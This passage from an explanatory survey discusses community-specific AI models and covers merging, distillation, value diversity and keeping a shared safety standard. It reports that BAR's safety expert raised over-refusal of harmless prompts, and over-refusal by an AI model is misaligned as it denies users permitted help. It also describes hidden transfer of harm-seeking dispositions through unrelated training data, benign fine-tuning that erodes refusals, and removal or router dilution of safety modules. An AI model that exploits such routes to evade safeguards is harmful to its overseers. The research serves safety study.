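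The paper's own method, ProDistill, uses a few examples from each task, without the correct answers. It gives each tuned model's change to each base model weight its own coefficient. It then adjusts these coefficients one layer at a time so that the merged model's internal representations of each task's examples come close to those of the model tuned for that task.

ProDistill merged eight image classifiers into one with an average accuracy of 86.0%, using 64 examples per task. The separate models averaged 90.5%, the best competing merge 79.9%, and a merge that used no data 69.2%. Even one example per task raised accuracy by more than seven points. The advantage was much smaller for two 13-billion-weight language models from 2023, one for mathematics and one for programming. ProDistill averaged 28.1% on four tests, compared with 27.2% for TIES.

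If the method worked as well for values, even a small community could supply the 64 questions. But whoever chose them would also decide where the merged model follows that community's model most closely.

### Values that pass through unrelated answers

A teacher can also pass on values through answers unrelated to those values. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers, tuning each teacher in a pair on survey answers to lean towards a different group. They divided groups by party, education or religion and used five training methods, which gave 15 pairs. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering pronouns, general knowledge and school mathematics.

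The researchers trained three small models on these answers alone, with no opinion questions in the training data. They then gave the models the opinion survey and compared students whose teachers came from the same pair. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often each side agreed with the first group, counting only answers that agreed with either group.

| Model | Opinion questions in the teachers' training | Other opinion questions |
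|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The effect is small, with students taking on between 2% and 9% of the teachers' difference on the questions from the teachers' training. But the average was in the expected direction for every training method, type of group, student model and test. A single pair would be weak evidence, since repeating the teachers' training with another random seed typically moved the teachers' scores by two to six points, but each student figure in the table averages 45 pairs.

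The students may have learned, in part, a habit of choosing high or low option numbers. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, the effect of the training mix on the tuned models' leanings usually reversed too. On the pronoun test, some teachers chose option 1 for 13% of the questions and others for 95%. This habit can't explain all of the transfer, because values also passed through lettered answers and written solutions to mathematics problems.

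In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a much larger effect for attitudes to harm. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B to serve as teachers, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Each student model learned only from one teacher's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. In scenarios that offered a harmful shortcut, Qwen2.5-7B avoided the shortcut 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. That gap of almost 28 points is close to the 31-point gap between the teachers. For Granite-4.1-8B, the gap was 23 points.

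The effect was weaker when the teachers were built on a Mistral model, and one of the three students then showed almost no effect. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why attitudes to harm passed from teacher to student so much more strongly than survey opinions. Tang and Yen also found smaller gaps, of seven and nine points, when the students wrote the replies and the teachers only scored them. The released models use distillation in this way. Having another model rewrite the teachers' answers didn't remove the effect.

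These results make it harder to trace where a shared model's values came from. A developer could search all the training material for opinions and find none. The developer could also draw the wrong conclusion from a log of which teacher scored which prompt, since a teacher that scored only mathematics might still have shifted the model's views on religion. Tang and Yen note that earlier studies found this kind of hidden transfer mainly between models with the same base, and developers often start the teachers and the student from the same model. Developers would therefore be sensible to test the values of every teacher, including those that contribute only skills.

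It is also difficult to trace a finished student back to its teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) studies how to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, but a shared model would have several teachers. The developer could distil the student again without one community's teacher and compare the results. This takes a full distillation run for each community, whereas the same check on a merged model needs no training.

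## Measuring how alike shared models' values are: the Community Alignment study

Merging, distillation and routing can only preserve differences that the separate models have learned, and whether they learn any depends on the training data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what people want from a chatbot with what 21 leading models write. They found that the usual way of collecting preferences hides much of the disagreement between people.

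### People's choices and models' answers

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and chose one of four short answers to each.

Most of the requests (70%) tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each of these requests had four answers. Two represented the ends of the dimension, and a third took a balanced position between them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B,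 an open model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0.

Participants' average scores centred on the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The pattern was much the same in all five countries, so the disagreement was mainly within countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were ordinary and not political.

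The researchers then had each model answer the same requests 20 times, and GPT-4o classified each reply by which side of the balanced answer it fell on. Its classifications matched the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of test pairs. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions.

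The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, so that side had two of the four options. With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. Many participants were evidently content with a typical model answer, at least when the alternatives were written to display a particular value.

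The exclusion also left few choices to score per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests tested the two dimensions, so an American who chose the default at the average rate had five or six choices left. Averages of so few choices vary a lot by chance, while each model's score used the full set of requests. Some of the extra variety among people is therefore noise, and the evidence that the models lean the same way is stronger than the evidence for how much more people vary.

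### When every answer leans the same way

Developers usually collect preferences by having a model write a few answers to a question and asking a person to pick the best. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose the kindest or clearest of them.

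The standard model of such choices shows what goes missing. Suppose a rater gives weight a to religious content and weight b to clarity. If two answers have religious content v₁ and v₂ and clarity c₁ and c₂, the probability that the rater prefers the first is

σ(a(v₁ − v₂) + b(c₁ − c₂))

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the two answers have the same religious content, a drops out of the formula. A devout rater and an atheist who care equally about clarity will then make the same choices on average, and collecting more comparisons of this kind won't reveal how they differ.

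This happened often with the survey requests. On average, four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, because 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A developer would then need about 23 answers to each question for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values.

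### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

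The researchers then tested whether more varied candidate answers made values easier to learn. They took questions from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o choose between answers as a rater who always prefers one value. They tuned a model on those choices, and GPT-4o judged how often its answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO.

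| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Drawing the answers from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but asking one model for four different answers helped far more. Zhang and colleagues describe win rates of around 70% to 90% after fine-tuning on these varied answers, though the rates for secular-rational values were only 55% to 70%. When they gave the 8-billion-weight model examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the varied answers had a lower win rate for survival values than the 21 models' answers, 43% compared with 49%.

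GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well a model learned GPT-4o's version of each value. Its version of traditional values might not match the views of people who hold them. The comparison between the three kinds of training data is still fair, because GPT-4o labelled all of them.

The researchers used the new sampling method to collect preferences from real people for the Community Alignment dataset, which Sun and colleagues later used to test CuMA. The dataset had almost 200,000 comparisons according to the abstract of a 2025 workshop version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and has since grown to 233,319, from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how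 much people disagree about the same answers.

The dataset also has gaps. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidate responses, so raters could choose only among the values that this one model expressed. Every rater had to know some English, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

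### Separate modules that learn the same values

The training experiment is close to a test of community modules, because each run produced a separate model tuned for one value. When the answers were sampled independently, most of these models stayed close to the original even though their goals were opposed. A developer who collected Indonesian and Swedish preferences this way could end up with two modules that give nearly the same answer about alcohol. Routing between them wouldn't restore the missing difference, and merging them would look harmless because there would be little disagreement to lose. Anyone comparing the two designs should therefore first check that the modules disagree where the communities do.

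Modules trained on a community's own material don't have this problem. In *Modular Pluralism* and in Suh and colleagues' experiment, for example, people supplied the range of views. Material written by another model carries a further risk, because distillation can pass on that model's values even through answers unrelated to them.

### Similarity across companies' models

Starting from different companies' models may not give a developer much more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a vector with an embedding model and measured the cosine similarity between vectors. For the 25 models they report in most detail, answers to the same request from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.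 The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers on the same topic will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models repeat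 themselves more than the topic alone explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

The repetition has persisted in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured an average similarity of 0.805 among each model's own responses. About 80% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river. Asking for more original answers made the most common idea less frequent but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

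People also compare time to a river, and neither study collected usable human answers to compare with the models'. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which examines whether models follow human legal judgements, cites such a comparison by Wenger and Kenett. On standard creativity tasks, the models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the answers were structured.

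Metaphors and advertisements reveal little about values, but *Artificial Hivemind* also has a more relevant result about reward models. The researchers collected 25 human ratings of each answer and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed. A developer who used one reward model to tune every community's module would be relying on it in cases of disagreement, where it is less accurate.

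### Measurements of values in 2026

Studies that measure values directly also find that models from different companies have similar values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values and a set of scenarios that required a decision. On the questionnaire, every pair of models had value profiles that correlated above 0.85, except the pairs that included Gemini, which averaged 0.70. In the scenarios, the models' profiles were almost identical. The people's profiles varied widely on both tests.

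However, the correlation between the values a model reported on the questionnaire and the values it acted on averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. This makes studies of models' choices especially useful. *Growth First, Care Second* presented 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On every forum, all three tended to choose exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. Someone who asked all three about moving away from their family could therefore get the same advice each time.

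Models can also agree with each other on values that few people hold. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted respondents to the World Values Survey into typical value profiles and found that most leading models were closest to a profile that only 10.5% of respondents have. On average, closed models were 87% farther from the global human mean than two people were from each other, and open models were 43% farther. Community modules built on such models would start from these shared leanings.

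### Minorities inside a module

Modules that differ from each other can still suppress disagreement within each community. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) calls this perspectival homogenization, which occurs when a step in a system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. Majority voting excludes the minority's labels, while a weighted average can give them too little influence. Consulting the wrong people can cause the same problem before labelling begins.

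Leaving out dissenting views within a population is a different problem from models being too alike. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe several content moderation systems, each trained on the majority view of a different population. The systems make different mistakes, so they aren't uniform as a group, but each one leaves out the dissenting views in its own population.

The alcohol figures show how much a pair of national modules could lose. If a share p of people answer yes to a question, the variance of the answers is p × (1 − p). With equal numbers of Indonesians and Swedes, 45% call drinking unacceptable, so the total variance is

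0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.248

The variance within the two countries averages

½ (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 0.103

About 42% of the variation is therefore within countries. Two modules that always gave their own country's majority answer would remove all of this within-country variation and exaggerate the difference between the countries from 76 percentage points to 100. In the Community Alignment survey, people differed mainly within countries on everyday requests, so national modules would capture even less of the disagreement there.

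Outvoted people may also know something the majority doesn't. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic, and argue that members of a marginalised group are often better at recognising hate speech against it. They think this knowledge comes from working with others to understand and resist the group's treatment, not from membership alone, so a developer who recruits a few people with the right demographic profile may still miss it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend recording disagreements and the reasons behind them, which a community could use to check whose views its module learned.

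### Fixed identities

A module can also turn a community into a stereotype. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared ten models with people in ten countries on 12 cultural topics. Even when the models matched a country's consensus, they tended to show more agreement than its people did. A national module trained on examples written by such a model would probably learn that exaggerated consensus.

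*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) reports that training models to suit majority preferences made their versions of autistic people's communication more stereotyped and less useful to autistic people, and that stronger training made the effect worse. The study proposes comparing a model's output for two personas. Nearly identical output suggests that the model has no stable picture of either community, while output that differs but is unfaithful to the original text suggests stereotyping. Community modules could fail in the same two ways, so a large difference between their outputs doesn't by itself show that they represent anyone well.

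### Personal models and the risk of fragmentation

One response is to adapt models to individuals instead of groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats, the model learns to be direct. Someone in the minority on tone, detail and formality gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem as motivation. Under the theorem, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but Gârbacea accepts that it doesn't formally apply to reward models.

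Gârbacea also claims that personalization can help minorities without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks. The claim that no one is made worse off depends on the system identifying each user's preferences correctly. In the earlier example with answers of 2 and 8, majority users were worse off than with a blended answer unless the router was right more than 91% of the time.

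The main social objection is that people could end up hearing only their own side. Gârbacea agrees that a personalized model might keep confirming what users already believe, and that it could lock in their current values by removing challenges that lead people to reconsider. Public debate would also suffer if people no longer shared the same basic information. Gârbacea's evidence on these filter bubbles is mainly a 2011 work by Pariser and a 2026 study of how easily users could escape them under different designs. The paper gives a more direct measurement of the opposite risk, reporting that the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models.

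Community modules would fragment people differently than personal models would. Members of one community would still get similar answers, but they might rarely see answers from another community's module. A developer could reduce this risk by letting users consult other modules or by showing several modules' answers together.

Critics also worry that auditors can't hold a system to account if it behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which style and tone can vary freely but factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, personalization needs safeguards such as transparency and a way for users to inspect and correct their profiles. Community modules are meant for these topics, so the safeguards would apply to most of what the modules do. Gârbacea proposes settling which topics count as matters of safety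 through open deliberation whose results people can challenge.

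## Keeping a common safety standard: two experiments

Gârbacea's bounded personalization requires the same protection from harm for everyone, but a developer with many community modules can't assume that every module provides it. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training data is harmless. Tuning a module for its community may therefore unintentionally make it less safe.

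### How harmless tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) documented the problem in models of that time. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them requests that a safe model should refuse. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 21.8%, and with 1,000 examples it was 22.1%.

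Later studies found the same effect with other data and newer models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it for separate datasets of school mathematics, film reviews and code. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), tuning Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on programming tasks lowered its refusal rate on a test of risky code by 17%. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines hundreds of models from three families, tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Similar data in different languages affected safety differently, and the effect also depended on the language of the test. The changes in safety were largely independent of changes in general ability, so a developer who checks only that a module still answers well could miss them.

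*DataShield* (2026) looked for the cause in the models' internal representations. After tuning on harmless data, these representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models were more likely to comply with the harmful ones. This makes sense if the tuning data consists of instructions followed by helpful answers, with no examples of refusals.

Tuning a model on values can make it safer or less safe. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tuned eight open models towards each of 15 values and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. The models refused more often after tuning for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after tuning for violence or deception. Refusals fell most after tuning for creativity, which few people would consider dangerous. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025)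 found that models tuned to individuals' values were more prone to harmful behaviour than untuned models, but only slightly riskier than models tuned for other purposes. Most of the added risk may therefore come from the tuning itself rather than from the values.

The remaining risk could fall unevenly on communities. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) gave models personas with different values and found that personas built around power or tradition led to harmful replies most reliably, and those built around universalism or self-direction less so. Communities disagree about what is harmful, so part of this gap may reflect what the graders counted as harmful. The researchers also tuned models on a shared set of "global citizenship" values. This reduced harm and kept the replies fairly faithful to the personas, though a model that ignored the persona was even safer.

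Regional models can be unsafe too. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia, had the highest rate of unsafe output of all the models tested on *IndoSafety* (2025), a safety test in Indonesian and several local languages. The researchers then used LoRA to tune Sailor2 on Indonesian safety examples.

### Merging and mixing across six languages

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving a model both general ability and safe behaviour in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian. The first tunes a single model on a mix of general and safety data, and the second tunes one model on each kind of data and then merges the two.

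All the models started from an early version of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights. The general data came from 10,000 English prompts translated into the other languages, and the safety data paired harmful prompts with safe replies. The researchers trained one model only on general data, one only on safety data, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data. They then merged the first two in four ways. Linear merging takes a weighted average of the two models, and SLERP follows an arc between their weights instead of a straight line. The other two methods were TIES and DARE-TIES, a variant that randomly drops some changes before the vote.

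The table shows how much each model reduced harmful replies compared with the starting model, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to ordinary prompts over the starting model's. The researchers ran everything twice, once with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and once with DPO added.

| Average over six languages, % | Harm reduction, fine-tuning | Win rate, fine-tuning | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
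|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Mixed data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat mixing on both measures in both runs, though its lead on safety was only 1.6 points with fine-tuning and 3.1 with DPO. TIES gave the safest merge with DPO but the least safe one with fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that the safest merging method for one type of training will also be the safest for another.

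The experiment may also have understated how well mixing can work. The researchers searched for good merging weights but kept the share of safety data in this comparison at 15%. With DPO, the model trained on safety data alone beat the mixed model on both measures, which suggests that a larger share would have helped. The starting model also had no special safety training, and even general data alone cut its harmful replies by about 40%. The experiment therefore tests how to establish a minimum level of safety, not how well an existing one lasts through local tuning.

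The averages hide large differences between languages. These are the reductions in harmful replies with DPO.

| Harm reduction, % | General data only | Safety data only | Mixed data | Linear | SLERP | TIES | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 33.4 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| Hindi | 45.6 | 62.8 | 42.7 | 46.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| Arabic | 36.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 69.4 | 61.1 |
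| French | 28.7 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 48.2 |
| Spanish | 28.6 | 67.0 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 66.2 | 48.3 |
| Russian | 34.4 | 77.9 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 75.5 | 62.6 |

Compared with mixing, every kind of merge improved safety in Hindi, French and Russian and reduced it in English. Three of the four English merges were less safe than either model that went into them. For every 100 harmful replies from the starting model, the general model would give about 41, the safety model about 24 and their linear merge about 67. Aakanksha and colleagues call the English result surprising and don't explain it. A developer who looked only at the six-language average would have missed it.

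### Why a shared goal suits merging

In another part of the study, which comes closer to merging community modules, the researchers tuned a separate model for each of six languages, with 15% safety data in each, and merged them with TIES. Compared with one model tuned on all six languages together, the merged model reduced harmful replies by up to 6.6% more and had a win rate up to 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general ability.

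A simple calculation suggests why safety can survive this kind of merge. Suppose each language's tuning changes the weights by a part s that all the models share, such as a greater tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a part e that is specific to the language. The average of k such changes is

s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

Merging k models by averaging them keeps what they share at full strength and weakens what is specific to each. If the specific parts are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√k as large as one of them, or about 41% with six models. This is useful for keeping a common safety standard, but when the specific parts are communities' values, the same weakening homogenizes those values.

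The result depends on every model having had safety training. If only one of the six had it, the merged model would keep a sixth of the change (s/6). The calculation also assumes that a model's behaviour follows predictably from its weights, and the English results show that it sometimes doesn't.

A developer can also train for safety after merging. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the fine-tuned models and then applied DPO, harmful replies fell by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when they applied DPO to each model before merging. However, the win rate was lower, at 74% instead of 78%. In a system with many communities, the developer would run one common round of safety training at the end, and could accidentally change the communities' values in the process.

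### SafeMERGE: repairing one module at a time

Merging can also restore safety within a single module. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) start with a LoRA adapter already tuned for a task. They train a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies, and merge the two only at layers where the first seems to have drifted from safe behaviour.

To find those layers, they subtract the weights of the model before its safety and instruction training from the weights afterwards. The difference V stands for the directions in which that training moved the layer. They then project the adapter's change ΔW onto these directions and measure the cosine of the angle between the change and its projection:

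ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Suppose V is the direction (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. A change of (0.8, 0.6) has a projection of (0.8, 0) and a cosine of 0.8 with that projection, so SafeMERGE keeps it. A change of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6, so SafeMERGE replaces it with a weighted average of itself and the safe adapter's change. Because the measure ignores sign, SafeMERGE also keeps a change of (−1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 but reverses the safety training.

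The method worked well in tests on four models tuned for mathematics or medical questions. A safety classifier judged the replies to harmful requests that were stated directly.

| Model and task | Harmful replies, %: original | Tuned | SafeMERGE | Task accuracy, %: original | Tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
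| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 ended up safer than before tuning and kept their gains in mathematics. Llama-2 recovered most of its safety. The next-best method, mixing safety examples into the tuning data, left 12.5% of Llama-3.1's replies harmful and its accuracy slightly lower. Choosing layers by the size of their changes instead of the direction worked much worse and cut Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics to 42.1%.

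The procedure suits a system with many modules, because the developer can train the safe adapter once and reuse it for every community. The repair needs no further training and can run on an ordinary processor. The threshold and the blend may still need adjusting, though good thresholds fell between 0.6 and 0.8 for all the models.

Values could be harder to preserve than mathematical skill, because V contains everything the model learned in its instruction training, including its tone and the values its developer preferred. If an Indonesian adapter moves the model away from those values, SafeMERGE might treat the change as a loss of safety and blend the adapter back towards the safe one. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test adapters tuned to values, so it is unclear how much of a community's contribution the merge would keep.

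### BAR: safety as a separate expert

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) put safety in a separate component. Their system, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adapts FlexOlmo, an earlier design from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-weight model already trained to follow instructions.

In the first stage, the researchers train each expert separately. Every layer of a language model contains an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token individually. In BAR, each expert has its own feed-forward networks. During training, the researchers pair it with an "anchor" expert, a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward networks that preserves existing abilities.

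The mathematics and code experts first undergo mid-training, which continues the original next-token training on a large specialised collection of text. They then learn from example answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts learn only from example answers. The researchers freeze the layers outside the experts during mid-training and gradually unfreeze them in the later steps. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together*, a shorter account of the work, explains that behaviours such as safety constraints and new output formats require changes to these shared layers.

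In the second stage, the researchers put the anchor and the four new experts into one model. Each training run may have changed the shared layers differently, so they average those layers. In the third stage, they freeze everything except the router, which they train on 5% of the example answers, drawn from every domain. BAR therefore combines both designs by merging the shared layers and routing among the experts.

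The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score averages seven categories, of which safety is one.

| Model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR before adding the safety expert | 46.5 | 74.9 |
| BAR with all experts | 49.1 | 94.0 |
| Plain merging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 78.5 |
| Plain merging, after mid-training | 6.5 | 9.1 |
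| One model trained further on each domain in turn | 45.3 | 93.1 |
| One model retrained on all the data, without mid-training | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| One model fully retrained, with mid-training | 50.5 | 90.4 |

Merging after mid-training produced a model that barely worked. Morrison and colleagues think mid-training moved the models too far apart, which fits Song and Zheng's bound on the loss from averaging. Without mid-training, the merged model worked but scored only 78.5 on safety. Only one model in this merge specialised in safety, which wasn't the case with the six language models, so averaging probably diluted what it had learned.

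BAR's safety advantage over single models trained on the same safety data is much smaller, at 0.9 to 3.6 points. Ai2 argues that in a single model, later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens safety behaviour learned earlier, and that separate experts avoid this. The scores are consistent with that, but for safety alone, including the safety data in training mattered more than training a separate expert on it.

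The separate expert did make maintenance easier. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the safety score by only 0.3. Upgrading the mathematics expert changed the safety score by 1.1 points. In a single model, either upgrade would have required retraining on every domain.

The average safety score also hides an increase in over-refusal. It combines four tests of whether the model avoids harmful replies with one test of whether it answers harmless prompts that look suspicious. Adding the safety expert raised the average of the first four from 68.9 to 95.5 but lowered the fifth from 98.8 to 88.0, so the model went from mishandling about one harmless prompt in 80 to about one in eight. The single model retrained without mid-training averaged 91.4 on the first four and still scored 98.8 on the fifth, a balance some developers would prefer.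 Over-refusal could be a particular problem for communities whose ordinary topics resemble harmful ones, such as a rural community that asks about guns and animal slaughter.

The safety score had already risen from 51.3 to 74.9 before the researchers added the safety expert, probably because they mixed general instruction data into every expert's training. Training the mathematics expert on mathematical examples alone lowered its safety score to 43.2, while adding general data raised it to 72.7. A developer could require every community to include some common data in its module's training data, so that the safety standard doesn't depend entirely on one expert.

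### Where to keep the safety floor

Anyone who can remove BAR's safety expert can remove most of what it added. The system still works without the expert and scores 74.9 on safety, so ordinary use might not reveal that the expert is missing. This matters most when people can download the modules and assemble them themselves.

A router can also weaken a safety expert without removing it. If the router scores the safety expert at 1 and two community experts at 3 each, the softmax gives the safety expert a weight of only 0.06. In BAR's main tests, all five experts were active for every token, though with different weights. With only one active expert per token, the safety score was 86.5, and scores for most other abilities fell far more.

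Written limits, such as OpenAI's red lines for national versions of ChatGPT, set a common standard, but the developer still has to choose where in the system to enforce it. The main options are the shared base model, an always-active module, and a filter outside the model.

| Place for the safety floor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Present in every version | Community tuning can weaken it |
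| Always-active module | The developer can update it separately | Other modules can counteract it, and someone with the weights can remove it |
| Filter outside the model | Community tuning doesn't change it | It can miss harm or block good answers, and works only where the developer runs it |

If the safety standard is built into the base model, every community starts with it, but tuning on harmless data can then erode it. A developer may be able to make it more durable by first pruning weights involved in producing harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by tuning pruned and ordinary models on harmless instructions. On a harmfulness scale, ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 after tuning and the pruned version scored 0.036. The benefit was smaller for larger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.224 without pruning and 0.153 with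 it.

Changing the base model is hard once communities have built on it. Morrison and colleagues note that upgrading BAR's anchor currently means retraining every expert. Similarly, if a developer found a safety gap in a base model with 20 community modules, fixing the base would mean retraining all 20, and some communities might no longer have the people or data to retrain theirs.

An always-active module avoids this. With adapters, the developer can add a safety adapter BₛAₛ outside the router, so that its weight is always 1:

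h = W₀x + BₛAₛx + g₁B₁A₁x + g₂B₂A₂x

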